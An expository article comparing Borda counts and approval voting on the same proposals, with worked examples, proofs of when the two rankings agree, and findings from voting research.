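# Borda counts and approval votes on the same proposals: when the rankings agree, when they differ, and what this shows about voters

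## What do a Borda count and an approval vote measure?

The Borda count and approval voting are two ways to rank proposals using the opinions of a group of voters. In a Borda count, each voter ranks all the proposals from best to worst. With m proposals, a voter's first choice gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. A proposal's Borda score is the sum of its points over all voters. In an approval vote, each voter marks every proposal they find acceptable, and a proposal's approval count is the number of voters who mark it.

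Jean-Charles de Borda proposed his method in Paris in 1770. Approval voting came two centuries later. Brams and Fishburn gave it an early full analysis in *Approval Voting* (1978), and several professional associations now use it to elect their officers.

Suppose a town with five voters has three proposals before it, for a library, a park and a swimming pool.

| Voter | Ranking | Approves |
|---|---|---|
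| 1 | library, park, pool | library, park |
| 2 | library, park, pool | library, park |
| 3 | library, pool, park | library |
| 4 | park, pool, library | park, pool |
| 5 | pool, park, library | pool, park |

The two tallies come out as follows.

| Proposal | Borda points from voters 1 to 5 | Borda score | Approval count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Park | 1 + 1 + 0 + 2 + 1 | 5 | 4 |
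| Pool | 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 | 4 | 2 |

The library wins the Borda count and the park wins the approval vote, although every voter voted honestly and kept the same preferences. A reversal is a pair of proposals, like these two, that the Borda scores order one way and the approval counts order the other way. This reversal occurs because voters 1 and 2 prefer the library to the park but approve both. Each of them gives the library one more Borda point than the park, while their approval ballots count the two equally.

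### What each ballot leaves out

A ranking doesn't show which options a voter finds acceptable. García-Lapresta and Martínez-Panero (2025), in *Combining the Borda Count with Approval and Disapproval Voting*, imagine three people planning a trip who all rank Budapest first, Athens second and Copenhagen third. One would be content with any of the three cities, another would accept Budapest or Athens, and the third would accept only Budapest, so their approval ballots all differ. Approval ballots also omit information, because they don't show which of the approved options a voter prefers. Three people who approve Budapest and Copenhagen and reject Athens cast the same ballot, even if one prefers Budapest, another prefers Copenhagen and the third is indifferent. Brams and Sanver (2006), in *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference*, conclude that rankings and approvals are different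 kinds of information and that neither can be derived from the other.

A voter who thinks all the town's proposals waste money still has to rank one first, which gives it two Borda points, but leaves the approval ballot blank.

Neither ballot records how strongly a voter feels. The Borda count puts equal steps between neighbouring places because, Borda argued, someone who knows only that a voter ranks A, B, C has no grounds for placing B nearer to A than to C. This argument weakens when more is known about the voter. García-Lapresta and Martínez-Panero point out that if the voter finds A acceptable, is neutral about B and finds C unacceptable, the step from A to B need not count the same as the step from B to C. It is safer to treat the 2, 1 and 0 points given to A, B and C as a scoring convention than as a measure of enthusiasm.

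### Approval lines, sincere votes and compatible ballots

The approval line is the point in a voter's ranking that separates the proposals the voter approves, above it, from those the voter does not, below it. Brams and Sanver draw it as a bar, so ab|cd stands for a voter who ranks four proposals in alphabetical order and approves the top two. With m proposals, the bar has m + 1 possible positions. At either extreme, the voter approves all the proposals or none, so the ballot cannot affect their order.

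That leaves each voter in the town with two positions that matter, after the first choice or after the second, so the five voters have 32 possible combinations. The library wins outright in 12 of these, the park wins outright in 4, and the other 16 end in a tie for first place. The Borda scores are 6, 5 and 4 in all 32 because the rankings don't change.

Sincere voting means filling in the ballot according to one's real preferences. A voter with a strict ranking has only one sincere Borda ballot but several sincere approval ballots. Brams and Fishburn count an approval ballot as sincere if a voter who approves a proposal also approves every proposal they like better. For a voter who ranks four proposals in the order a, b, c, d, approving a and c is insincere because it skips b. Approving a alone is sincere, and so is approving a and b, or a, b and c. So even when everyone votes sincerely,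 their rankings do not determine the approval result, and theorists dispute whether this freedom to choose how many proposals to approve is a virtue or a vice.

A ranking and an approval ballot are compatible when the ranking places every approved proposal above every unapproved one. Terzopoulou, Lang and Zwicker (2025), in *Approval compatible voting rules*, illustrate this with a voter who approves two proposals out of four. Four rankings are compatible with that ballot, because the approved pair and the unapproved pair can each be ranked in either order. In general, a ballot with k approvals out of m proposals is compatible with k! × (m − k)! rankings. For five approvals out of ten, that is 14,400 rankings.

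Most comparisons of the two methods assume compatible ballots, but honest voters could break this assumption. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026), in *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, model voters who see the proposals one at a time and approve a proposal only if it is acceptable and better than everything they have already seen. A voter who prefers x to y and y to z, finds all three acceptable, and sees them in the order z, x, y would approve z and x but not y, because y is worse than x. The ballot then includes z but not y, even though the voter prefers y to z.

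In the same model, the order of presentation can change the winner. Two voters prefer a to b, three prefer b to a, and all of them find their second choice acceptable. If everyone sees their own favourite first, b wins by 3 approvals to 2. If everyone sees a first, a wins by 5 to 3. The model assumes that every voter has the bias at full strength, so it shows that incompatible ballots are possible but not how common they are.

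### How top-k counts connect the two methods

A positional scoring rule gives each place in a ranking a fixed number of points. A lower place never gets more points than a higher one, and the top place gets more than the bottom one. The Borda count is a positional scoring rule, and so is plurality, which gives one point to a first choice and none to any other. An approval vote usually is not, because a second choice can get a point from one voter and none from another. In the town, for example, voter 1 approves their second choice and voter 3 does not.

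An approval vote does become a positional scoring rule if every voter approves the same number of proposals, k. This is the case of a common line at k. A proposal's approval count is then simply its top-k count, the number of voters who rank it among their first k. (A looser assumption also works: Regenwetter and Tsetlin (2004), in *Approval voting and positional voting methods*, show that approval voting mimics some positional rule whenever the number of proposals a voter approves is statistically independent of how the voter ranks them.)

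Top-k counts also make up the Borda score. Consider one voter who puts proposal x in place r. The Borda count gives x m − r points for this. The same voter adds one to the top-k count of x for every k from r up to m − 1, and there are exactly m − r such values of k. So the voter's Borda points equal the voter's total contribution to the top-k counts. Adding over all voters gives

B(x) = T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + Tₘ₋₁(x)

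where B(x) is the Borda score of x and Tₖ(x) is its top-k count. The sum stops at m − 1 because the top-m count equals the number of voters for every proposal and separates nothing.

Llamazares and Peña derive a more general version for all positional scoring rules in *Scoring rules and social choice properties*. In their formula, the weight on the top-k count is the drop in points between place k and place k + 1. Plurality's only drop comes after first place, so all its weight falls on T₁. The Borda count drops by one point at every step, so it weights all the top-k counts equally. A Borda score divided by m − 1 is the average of these counts.

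A Borda count thus adds up the approval results for every possible common line, while an approval vote with a common line uses only one of them. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* shows how much the results can differ from one line to another. Two voters rank four proposals A, D, B, C; two rank them B, D, A, C; and one ranks them C, A, B, D.

| Proposal | Line at 1 | Line at 2 | Line at 3 | Borda score |
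|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

With a line at 2, D wins outright, although nobody ranks it first. With a line at 1 or 3, A and B tie for the win. The Borda scores combine all three columns and put A first and D third. If every column had put the proposals in the same order, the Borda scores would have done so too. This is one of several conditions that guarantee the two methods agree.

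### The Condorcet winner

A Condorcet winner is a proposal that a majority prefers to each other proposal in one-to-one comparisons. Even when there is one, neither a Borda count nor an approval vote is guaranteed to pick it. The name comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who objected to Borda's method because it could fail to pick such a proposal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an election with 21 voters and four proposals in which C beats each rival head to head, including B by 11 votes to 10, but B wins the Borda count by 44 points to 38. A proposal's Borda score equals the total number of votes it receives across its head-to-head contests, which for B is 13 + 10 + 21 = 44. The Borda count therefore reflects the size of every victory and defeat, while Condorcet's criterion depends only on which proposal wins each contest. B's unanimous win over D makes up for its narrow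 loss to C.

Approval voting can also miss the Condorcet winner. Brams and Sanver give an example with three voters, whose ballots are ab|c, b|ac and c|ab. Each ballot ranks the proposals from left to right, and the voter approves those before the bar. Proposal b wins the approval vote with two approvals, but a is the Condorcet winner because it beats each rival by two votes to one. Proposal a also has the highest Borda score, with 4 points against 3 for b and 2 for c.

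### Four things that "the rankings agree" can mean

Someone who reports that a Borda count and an approval vote agreed may mean that both methods produced the same winner, the same leading group (such as the top two when there is money for two), or the same order of all the proposals. They may also mean that the Borda scores and approval counts are highly correlated, with a coefficient close to the maximum of 1.

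Even in the town's small vote, the library and the park are the top two under both methods, but in opposite order. The two methods would therefore select the same projects if the council could afford two, but different ones if it could afford only one.

If a Borda count and an approval vote put the proposals in the same full order, they also have the same winner and the same leading group of any size. Agreement on the winner or on a leading group doesn't guarantee the same full order, and a high correlation between the scores doesn't guarantee any of these kinds of agreement. For example, twenty voters with compatible ballots can give four proposals Borda scores of 50, 49, 12 and 9 and approval counts of 15, 16, 2 and 1. The correlation between the two sets of numbers is 0.998, but the winners differ. The correlation is so high because both methods separate two popular proposals from two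 unpopular ones, and the close contest at the top has little effect on it.

Agreement on the winner is also much more common than agreement on the full order. Comparisons of Borda with plurality show this, since plurality is an approval vote in which every voter approves only their first choice. Wilson and Pritchard (2012), in *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis*, consider three proposals and a very large electorate, and assume that every way of dividing the voters among the six possible rankings is equally likely. Borda and plurality then choose the same winner with probability 0.824, but produce the same full order with probability only 0.565.

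In real data, voting rules also often pick the same winner but rank the other options differently. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) applies several voting rules to a large collection of rankings from sources such as the Tour de France, boxing and comparisons of cities, treating each ranking as one voter's ballot. Borda and plurality picked the same winner in 74 percent of cases, but the average rank correlation between their full orders was no higher than 0.5. In *An Introduction to Vote-Counting Schemes*, Levin and Nalebuff (1995) recounted 30 British union elections under nine rules. All the rules except plurality and the single transferable vote always ranked the same proposal or candidate first, but they differed on the lower places.

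How closely the two rankings must agree depends on the claim. If a committee only needs to fund one project, a shared winner is enough. But to claim that an approval vote can replace a Borda count, or that approval ballots reveal the Borda ranking, both methods must put all m proposals in the same order, with no reversal in any of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Ten proposals form 45 pairs, and a shared winner rules out a reversal only in the nine that include the winner.

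## When must the two rankings agree?

Proving that a Borda count and an approval vote must agree on the full order requires ruling out a reversal in every pair of proposals. Four conditions each rule out reversals, some for a single pair and some for all pairs at once. None is necessary, since the two methods can also agree by chance or because no contest is close.

The proofs all assume compatible ballots, and real voters mostly meet this assumption. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *Dichotomous Preferences*, examined three surveys in which people both rated the options and marked the ones they approved. Two surveys covered the French presidential elections of 2017 and 2022, and the third covered a 2019 state election in Austria. Depending on the survey, 10 to 30 percent of respondents rated an option they rejected at least as highly as one they approved. Some of these cases are ties, which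 don't violate the assumption because a voter who had to rank the tied options could put the approved one first. Considerably fewer people rated a rejected option strictly higher than an approved one.

### All voters share one ranking

Suppose every voter ranks x above y. If ballots are compatible, anyone who approves y also approves x, so x gets at least as many approvals as y. Its lead is the number of voters whose approval line falls between the two, so x and y tie if no line falls there. When all voters share one ranking, this holds for every pair, and the Borda scores follow the shared ranking. Approval counts can then tie proposals that Borda scores separate, but they can't reverse their order.

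For example, suppose five voters all rank four proposals in the order A, B, C, D. Two of them approve only A, and three approve A, B and C. The Borda scores are 15, 10, 5 and 0, and the approval counts are 5, 3, 3 and 0. B and C tie in approvals because no voter approved B without also approving C. For approval counts to reproduce a shared ranking of m proposals without ties, at least one voter must place their approval cutoff in each of the m − 1 gaps between adjacent proposals. Ten proposals therefore require at least nine voters.

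Ten proposals can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so voters are unlikely to all choose the same ranking unless the group is very small or the list is very short. They are more likely to all agree on the order of a single pair, for instance when one proposal is a cheaper version of another. The proof applies to that pair even if voters disagree about everything else.

The two rankings can differ even when voters are nearly unanimous. Suppose 19 of 20 voters rank the library first, the park second and the pool third, and approve the first two. The last voter ranks the park first, the library second and the pool third, and approves only the park. The library wins the Borda count by 39 points to 21, but the park wins the approval vote by 20 to 19. One voter can decide the approval vote because the other 19 approve both the library and the park, leaving them tied.

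### One proposal leads at every line

Even when voters disagree about x and y, no common line can reverse the pair if the top-k count of x is at least as high as that of y for every k from 1 to m − 1. Borda scores are sums of top-k counts, so x's Borda score is at least as high as y's. With a common line at k, the approval counts are the top-k counts themselves, so x also has at least as many approvals as y.

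The same is true if voters approve different numbers of proposals, as long as the number is independent of the ranking. Let qₖ be the share of voters who approve exactly k proposals. Independence means that these voters hold the various rankings in the same proportions as the whole electorate, so they contribute qₖTₖ(x) approvals to x. The approval count of x is therefore

A(x) = q₁T₁(x) + q₂T₂(x) + … + qₘTₘ(x)

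and no term is smaller for x than for y. The equation is exact if the proportions match exactly. If voters choose their lines at random, it gives the expected approval count, and chance can still reverse a close pair.

The converse holds for common lines. If x has the higher Borda score but a lower top-k count than y at some k, a common line at that k puts y ahead. In the town's vote, for example, the library leads the park by three first choices to one, but four voters put the park in their top two and only three put the library there. A common line at 2 therefore gives the park the win.

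The earlier election with five voters and the proposals A, B, C and D has pairs of both kinds.

| Pair, Borda leader first | Borda scores | Common line that reverses the pair |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 and 9 | none |
| A and C | 10 and 3 | none |
| B and C | 9 and 3 | none |
| A and D | 10 and 8 | at 2, by 4 approvals to 3 |
| B and D | 9 and 8 | at 2, by 4 approvals to 2 |
| D and C | 8 and 3 | at 1, by 1 approval to 0 |

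All three reversible pairs include D, which four of the five voters rank second and nobody ranks first. If voters approve only their first choice, D gets no approvals and falls behind C, despite D's large Borda lead over C.

If voters' approval lines depend on their rankings, x can lead or tie y in every top-k count and still lose the approval vote. Suppose three voters rank x, y, z and approve x and y, while two voters rank y, x, z and approve only y. Proposal x leads 3 to 2 in first choices, ties 5 to 5 in the top-two counts, and wins the Borda count 8 to 7. But y wins the approval vote 5 to 3, because x's supporters also approve y, while y's supporters don't approve x.

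When the condition holds, x also stays ahead under many other voting methods. In *Positional voting systems generated by cumulative standings functions*, Llamazares and Peña consider every rule that scores a proposal by its top-k counts and never lowers the score when a count rises. These include all the positional scoring rules and more unusual ones, such as multiplying the counts together. A proposal wins under all these rules exactly when it wins under every common line. The result for scoring rules alone is older, and Llamazares and Peña trace it to Fishburn, Saari and others.

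How often the condition holds depends on the pair. A rough benchmark comes from impartial culture, the assumption that each voter is equally likely to hold any possible ranking. With three proposals and many voters, the lead of x over y in first choices and its lead in top-two counts then have a correlation of 1/2, so the same proposal leads in both with probability 2/3. Real voters don't choose rankings at random, and a broadly popular proposal will usually lead an unpopular one at every k. Pairs of a divisive proposal and a widely tolerated one are much more likely to fail the condition.

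### Approval as a positional rule

The positional rule that an approval vote mimics when lines are independent of rankings can be worked out from the shares qₖ. A voter who puts x in place j approves it if they approve at least j proposals. The probability of this is

wⱼ = qⱼ + qⱼ₊₁ + … + qₘ

so the expected approval count of x is the score it would get from a rule that gives wⱼ points for place j. If half the voters approve one of four proposals, 30 percent approve two and 20 percent approve three, the four places are worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 points.

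The points match Borda's when equal shares of voters approve 1, 2, …, m − 1 proposals. Each share is then 1/(m − 1), and place j is worth (m − j)/(m − 1) points, which is the Borda score for that place divided by m − 1. Expected approval counts are therefore proportional to Borda scores. Voters who approve everything or nothing do not change the order.

We can check this on the election with A, B, C and D by replacing each of the five voters with three people who share that voter's ranking. The first approves only the top proposal, the second approves the top two and the third approves the top three. The 15 ballots give 10 approvals to A, 9 to B, 3 to C and 8 to D, the same as the Borda scores from the original five voters.

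The assumption of independence is called the size-independent model. Under this model, as Regenwetter and Grofman (1998) state in *Choosing subsets*, the probability that a voter approves a particular set equals the probability that they approve that many proposals times the probability that they rank everything in the set above everything outside it. Barbaro and Kurella equate the model with drawing an approval line through a ranking, but it also requires independence. In the example where y won by 5 approvals to 3, every ballot was compatible with its ranking and the model still failed.

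Terzopoulou and colleagues credit the equal-shares result to Regenwetter and Tsetlin. MacIver makes the same argument in a blog post, *The Borda Count as a Randomized Limit of Approval Voting*, where each voter picks a number between 1 and m − 1 at random and approves that many proposals.

An earlier paper, Gehrlein's *Borda efficiency of constant scoring rules with large electorates* (1981), identifies the common line most likely to select the Borda winner under impartial culture. With many voters, it is a line at half the proposals, or at either of the two nearest whole numbers if m is odd. Lines at k and m − k are equally likely to select the Borda winner. The proof relies on the correlation between the points that a place earns under the two methods, which is √(3k(m − k)/(m² − 1)). With ten proposals, the correlation is 0.87 if everyone approves five and 0.52 if everyone approves one.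 With many voters under impartial culture, the probability that a given pair reverses is then about 16 percent for a line at 5 and about 33 percent for a line at 1. Even the best common line therefore leaves many reversals, whereas equal shares remove them all from the expected counts.

Actual counts still vary around their expected values. Suppose 1,000 voters rank three proposals and each tosses a coin to decide whether to approve one or two. The standard deviation of the approval gap between two proposals is then at most about 16. A Borda lead of 100 points gives an expected approval lead of 50 votes, so a reversal is very unlikely. But a lead of 10 points gives an expected approval lead of only 5 votes, and the chance of a reversal can be more than a third.

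#### Do real voters fit the model?

Independence has some support from Regenwetter and Grofman, who applied the model to ten approval elections with three candidates and found that it fitted seven. With three candidates, the model implies that among ballots naming one person, a candidate's share can't exceed the fraction of two-name ballots that include that candidate. Ballots can pass this test even when the lines depend on the rankings, so the seven successes are modest evidence for independence. The three failures are stronger evidence against assuming it in general.

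Equal shares are much less realistic. Regenwetter and Grofman analyse a three-candidate election of the Mathematical Association of America in which 3,317 voters approved one candidate and only 469 approved two. Of those who approved one or two, that is 88 and 12 percent. If the model holds, a second place counted for 0.12 of a first place, compared with 0.5 in a Borda count, so the approval vote worked almost like plurality.

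Barbaro and Kurella's surveys differ from equal shares in another way. The figures in brackets show what equal shares would give.

| Survey | Options | Approved one | Approved two | Approved three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grenoble, 2017 | 11 | 17.5% (10%) | 38.0% (10%) | 42.6% (80%) |
| Graz, 2019 | 6 | 21.8% (20%) | 47.9% (20%) | 28.7% (60%) |
| France, 2022 | 12 | 8.5% (9%) | 22.9% (9%) | 66.2% (82%) |

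In Grenoble, only 10 of 1,069 respondents approved more than six of the 11 candidates. If every number of approvals had been equally common, more than 400 would have done so. MacIver calls the random-number model highly unrealistic and guesses that most voters would approve either very few options or nearly all of them. In Grenoble, the overwhelming majority approved two or three.

Unequal shares can change the order, but they don't always. With the shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent used above, the expected approval counts for A, B, C and D are 2.9, 2.6, 1.0 and 2.0, which gives the Borda order of A, B, D, C. With shares of 10, 80 and 10 percent, the counts are 3.1, 2.3, 1.0 and 3.6, so D wins.

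A weaker condition is enough when the shares fall as k rises, so that more voters approve one proposal than two, more approve two than three, and so on. The points for successive places then drop by smaller and smaller steps. Viappiani (2020), in *Robust Winner Determination in Positional Scoring Rules with Uncertain Weights*, studies such convex weights, which are common in sports. In that case x doesn't need to lead y in every top-k count. It is enough for x to lead in the running totals T₁, T₁ + T₂, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ and so on, because the equation for A(x) can be rewritten, apart from a constant, as

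(q₁ − q₂)T₁ + (q₂ − q₃)(T₁ + T₂) + … + qₘ₋₁(T₁ + … + Tₘ₋₁)

where none of the multipliers is negative. The last running total is the Borda score. With three proposals there are only two totals, first choices and the Borda score, so the expected counts can reverse a pair only if the Borda leader trails in first choices. The shares in the mathematicians' election fell in this way, but in all three surveys more people approved two options than one.

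### Voters who see only two levels

The last condition is that each voter finds some proposals acceptable and the rest unacceptable, and is indifferent within each group. Economists call such preferences dichotomous. The condition doesn't restrict how many proposals each voter approves. A Borda ballot for such preferences must allow ties, and the usual convention gives tied proposals the average of the points for the places they occupy.

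Take a voter who approves a of the m proposals. The approved ones occupy places 1 to a, which are worth m − 1 down to m − a points, so each gets m − (a + 1)/2. The others occupy the remaining places and each get (m − a − 1)/2. The gap between an approved and an unapproved proposal is

m − (a + 1)/2 − (m − a − 1)/2 = m/2

and a has dropped out. Every voter who approves x but not y adds m/2 to the Borda lead of x over y, every voter who approves y but not x subtracts m/2, and everyone else adds nothing. Hence

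B(x) − B(y) = (m/2) × (A(x) − A(y))

The two methods give identical orders, including any ties.

Suppose the five voters in the town keep their approval ballots but are indifferent among the proposals they approve and among those they don't. With three proposals, each ballot then gives an approved proposal 1.5 more Borda points than an unapproved one.

| Proposal | Borda points from voters 1 to 5 | Borda score | Approval count |
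|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 1.5 + 1.5 + 2 + 0 + 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Park | 1.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Pool | 0 + 0 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

The park now wins both votes. The approval ballots are the same as before, but voters 1 and 2 each give the library one fewer Borda point.

Vorsatz (2006), in *Scoring rules on dichotomous preferences*, proves that the two methods coincide for such voters and that the Borda count is the only scoring rule under which they can never gain by misreporting their preferences. Borda is also the only scoring rule with the constant gap. Let Sₐ be the total points for the first a places and S the total for all places. If the average for the first a places exceeds the average for the rest by the same number c for every a, then Sₐ = aS/m + ca(m − a)/m. Subtracting each total from the next gives the points for each place, which fall by 2c/m from one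 place to the next, and a scoring rule with equal steps is by definition a Borda count.

Whether the two rankings must agree depends on how ties are scored. If tied proposals all received the points for the best place in their group, the gap would be a instead of m/2, and a voter who approved four proposals would have four times the influence of a voter who approved one. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2008), in *A continuous rating method for preferential voting*, find a similar sensitivity in their own, more complicated method. One variant treats unapproved options as tied and always orders the options by their approvals. The main variant treats the voter's preferences among unapproved options as unstated, and it can give a different order.

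Even when ballots forbid ties, the Borda and approval rankings can still agree if ties are broken evenly. Terzopoulou and colleagues make two copies of each approval ballot and rank the tied proposals alphabetically in one copy and in reverse alphabetical order in the other. Each additional approval then raises a proposal's Borda score by the same amount, so the two rankings agree. They can differ if every voter breaks ties in the same order. Suppose three voters approve the library and the park, a fourth approves only the park, and all four break ties in the order library, park, pool. The park leads by 4 approvals to 3, but the library wins the Borda count by 7 points to 5.

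Few people are likely to be exactly indifferent within each group, so Barbaro and Kurella tested looser versions of the idea. In one, a voter counts as weakly dichotomous if their ratings vary less within the approved and unapproved groups than between them. Between 50 and 70 percent of respondents in the three surveys met this standard, although under one measure of variation the figure for Graz was only 39 percent. Barbaro and Kurella also looked for clusters in the ratings alone, using data on more than 200,000 respondents in 172 elections as well as the three surveys. Two clusters described the ratings best by far for 50 to 65 percent of people.

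These looser versions don't guarantee that the two methods agree. One of Barbaro and Kurella's invented voters rates three rejected candidates at 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, and three approved ones at 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9. On a strict Borda ballot, the step from 1.4 to 1.7 is worth one point, while the smaller difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is worth two. Slight preferences among the approved or among the rejected candidates may cancel out if they vary from voter to voter, but if most voters lean the same way, these preferences add up, as the tie-breaks did for the library. Nearly dichotomous preferences therefore bring the Borda count close to an approval vote only if voters can report near-ties as ties, or if their slight preferences roughly balance.

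## How can the favourite of a few beat a compromise that everyone approves?

Most voters prefer some of the proposals they approve to others, so the two methods can produce different rankings. A proposal that a small group ranks very high gets many Borda points from few people and tends to do better in the Borda count, while a compromise that nearly everyone accepts but few love tends to do better in the approval vote. When the two compete for first place, the favourite can win the Borda count and the compromise can win the approval vote.

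### Ten voters and six proposals

Suppose ten voters rank six proposals, called P to U, and each voter approves their top three. Four voters rank P first, with the rankings PRQSTU, PSQTUR, PTQURS and PUQRST. The other six rank P fourth, with the rankings RSQPTU, UTQPSR, TRQPUS, SUQPRT, RUQPST and TSQPUR. All ten rank Q third.

P gets 5 points from each of its four supporters and 2 points from each of the other six voters, which makes 32. Q gets 3 points from everyone, which makes 30.

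| Proposal | Borda score | Approval count |
|---|---|---|
| P | 32 | 4 |
| Q | 30 | 10 |
| R, S, T and U | 22 each | 4 each |

P wins the Borda count although six voters don't approve it. Its four supporters each rank it two places above Q, which gives P a lead of 8 points, and the other six voters each rank Q one place above P, which reduces the lead to 2. Q wins the approval vote, although nobody ranks it first or second, because P's supporters approve both proposals while the other six voters approve Q but not P.

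Since a Borda score is the sum of a proposal's top-k counts, those counts show where the reversal comes from.

| Common line at | Top-k count of P | Top-k count of Q | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | P by 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | P by 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | Q by 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | tie |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | tie |
| Sum (Borda score) | 32 | 30 | P by 2 |

Q is ahead on approvals only when voters approve exactly their top three proposals, as these voters do.

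Q is also the Condorcet winner, because six of the ten voters prefer it to each of the other five proposals. P wins the Borda count because it beats R, S, T and U by 7 votes to 3, while Q beats them by only 6 to 4. But if three voters moved Q up from third place to second, Q would win the Borda count by 33 points to 32, and its approval count would stay the same.

### How small can the group be?

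Suppose n voters each rank m proposals and approve their top k. Everyone approves Q, so every voter ranks it in the top k and gives it at least m − k points. Q's Borda score is therefore at least n(m − k).

Now suppose a share s of the voters approves P. Each of them can give P at most m − 1 points, by ranking it first. The others can give it at most m − k − 1 points each, by ranking it just below their line. P's Borda score is therefore at most

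n[s(m − 1) + (1 − s)(m − k − 1)] = n(m − k − 1 + sk)

For P to beat Q, this must be greater than n(m − k). That requires sk > 1, or

s > 1/k

The share of voters who must approve P does not depend on the total number of proposals. If each voter approves only one, a proposal that everyone approves is everyone's first choice, and P cannot beat it. If each voter approves two, P needs the approval of more than half the voters. If each approves three, it needs more than a third, and if each approves five, more than a fifth. In the example, P needs at least four supporters, since with three it could score at most 29.

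If voters approve different numbers of proposals, the same argument works with k replaced by the average number of proposals approved by the voters who approve P. The number that other voters approve doesn't affect the bound.

Q is easier to beat if even one voter doesn't approve it. Suppose nine voters rank Q third and one ranks it last, so that Q has 27 Borda points and nine approvals. Three supporters are then enough for P to beat Q, because three first places and seven fourth places are worth 29 points.

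The bound is a minimum, and P reaches it only with help from voters who don't approve it. In the example, P gets 12 of its 32 points from the six voters who rank it just below their line. If those six ranked P last, it would have only 20 points. A proposal that its supporters rank first and everyone else ranks last gets s(m − 1) points per voter, so to beat Q it needs

s > (m − k)/(m − 1)

Suppose voters rank six proposals, giving 5 points to their first choice and 0 to their last, and approve every proposal to which they give at least 3 points. A compromise that everyone approves then averages at least 3 points. If a rival proposal is ranked first by its supporters and last by everyone else, it needs the support of more than 60 percent of the voters to beat the compromise on the Borda count. A small group's favourite can therefore win only if the other voters find it fairly tolerable.

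### A proposal just below everyone's line

A proposal with a high Borda score and few approvals may not be the favourite of a small group. Suppose the ten voters keep the same rankings but approve only their top two. The Borda scores don't change, but Q loses all its approvals because nobody ranks it first or second, while P, R, S, T and U have four each.

Q now has the second-highest Borda score and the lowest approval count, but no group strongly favours it, since every voter ranks it third. R has only 22 Borda points but four approvals. Two voters rank it first and three rank it last. Someone who tried to infer the rankings from these totals would mistake Q for the divisive favourite and R for the compromise.

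Q could even win the Borda count with no approvals. The other five proposals share 120 points, so if they split them evenly, each would get 24, and Q would get 30.

A sharply divisive proposal and a middling one can also have the same Borda score and the same approval count. If ten people each rank six proposals and approve their top three, a proposal that four voters rank first and six rank last gets a Borda score of 20 and four approvals. A proposal that four voters rank third, two rank fourth and four rank fifth gets the same totals.

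The totals reveal which places voters gave a proposal when its Borda score is at an extreme. If every voter approves their top three proposals, a proposal with four approvals can have any Borda score from 12 to 32. P's score of 32 is the maximum, so it must come from four first places and six fourth places. But this inference requires knowing that every voter approved exactly three proposals, and most scores fall well inside the range, where different sets of places can give the same totals.

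A more reliable method is to list the places that voters gave a proposal, separately for those who approved it and those who didn't.

| Proposal and line | Places given by approvers | Places given by others | Borda points from approvers and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, line at 3 | four firsts | six fourths | 20 + 12 |
| Q, line at 3 | ten thirds | none | 30 + 0 |
| Q, line at 2 | none | ten thirds | 0 + 30 |
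| R, line at 2 | two firsts, two seconds | one fourth, two fifths, three lasts | 18 + 4 |

Everyone who approves P ranks it first, which marks it as a group's favourite. Every voter ranks Q just inside the approval line when the line is at 3, as one would expect of a broad compromise, and just outside it when the line is at 2. R's rankings range from first to last. An analyst can make this comparison only if the data link each voter's ranking to that voter's approvals, which separate published tallies don't do.

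### Doesn't the Borda count favour compromises?

In the ten-voter example, the Borda count ranks a group's favourite above a compromise, though many writers say the method does the opposite. Moravian University's textbook page *Borda Count* notes that people sometimes call it a consensus-based system. In its example, Seattle gets 51 percent of the first choices but loses to Tacoma, which is probably the best compromise location. Emerson (2026), in *Democracy is for everybody not just a majority*, recommends a modified Borda count for decision-making, arguing that politics is the art of compromise and voters should be able to express a compromise view.

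These descriptions mostly contrast Borda with methods based on first choices, and they are right about that contrast. If everyone ranks Q third, it gets no points under plurality and 30 under Borda. Levin and Nalebuff expect a Borda winner to have alienated no large minority, but they add that the method also rewards strong preferences to some extent. P benefits from both features because four voters rank it first and none ranks it below fourth.

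Barbaro (2025), in *Election methods and political polarization*, also makes a formal case that Borda helps keep divisive candidates from winning. The model has three candidates and three groups of voters, none containing half the voters. One large group ranks a polarising candidate first, another large group ranks that candidate last, and a smaller group of moderates may hold any other ranking. Barbaro proves that whenever the Borda count elects a polarising candidate in this model, plurality does too, and so does the Condorcet method if there is a Condorcet winner. Plurality and the Condorcet method can each elect a polarising candidate when Borda does not, so Borda is the most resistant of the three.

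This result doesn't conflict with the ten-voter example, because P isn't polarising in Barbaro's sense. Barbaro defines a consensus candidate as one whom no voter ranks last, and both P and Q meet that definition. The two methods differ partly in the kind of compromise they favour. A proposal loses Borda points for every place it falls in a voter's ranking, so the Borda count favours a compromise that nobody ranks very low. In an approval vote, a proposal loses a voter's support only when it falls below that voter's approval line, and it doesn't matter how far below, so the method favours a compromise that most people find acceptable, even if the rest detest it.

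An approval vote can therefore choose the more divisive option. Barbaro describes a case in which large groups approve one candidate each and moderates approve two. Suppose, for instance, that 100 voters have these preferences:

| Voters | Ranking | Approve |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | A, B, C | A |
| 40 | B, C, A | B |
| 15 | B, A, C | B and A |

A wins the approval vote by 60 to 55, although 40 voters rank A last. Nobody ranks B last, and B wins the Borda count by 155 points to 105. Here the broadly acceptable candidate does better under Borda, the reverse of what happened with P and Q.

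*Voting for Compromises* (Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier, 2022) found a similar reversal in experiments where the winning option determined how much money participants earned. The experiments divided 180 people into 30 electorates of six, with equal numbers of three types of voter. Each type had a selfish option that paid voters of that type 95 units and the others much less.

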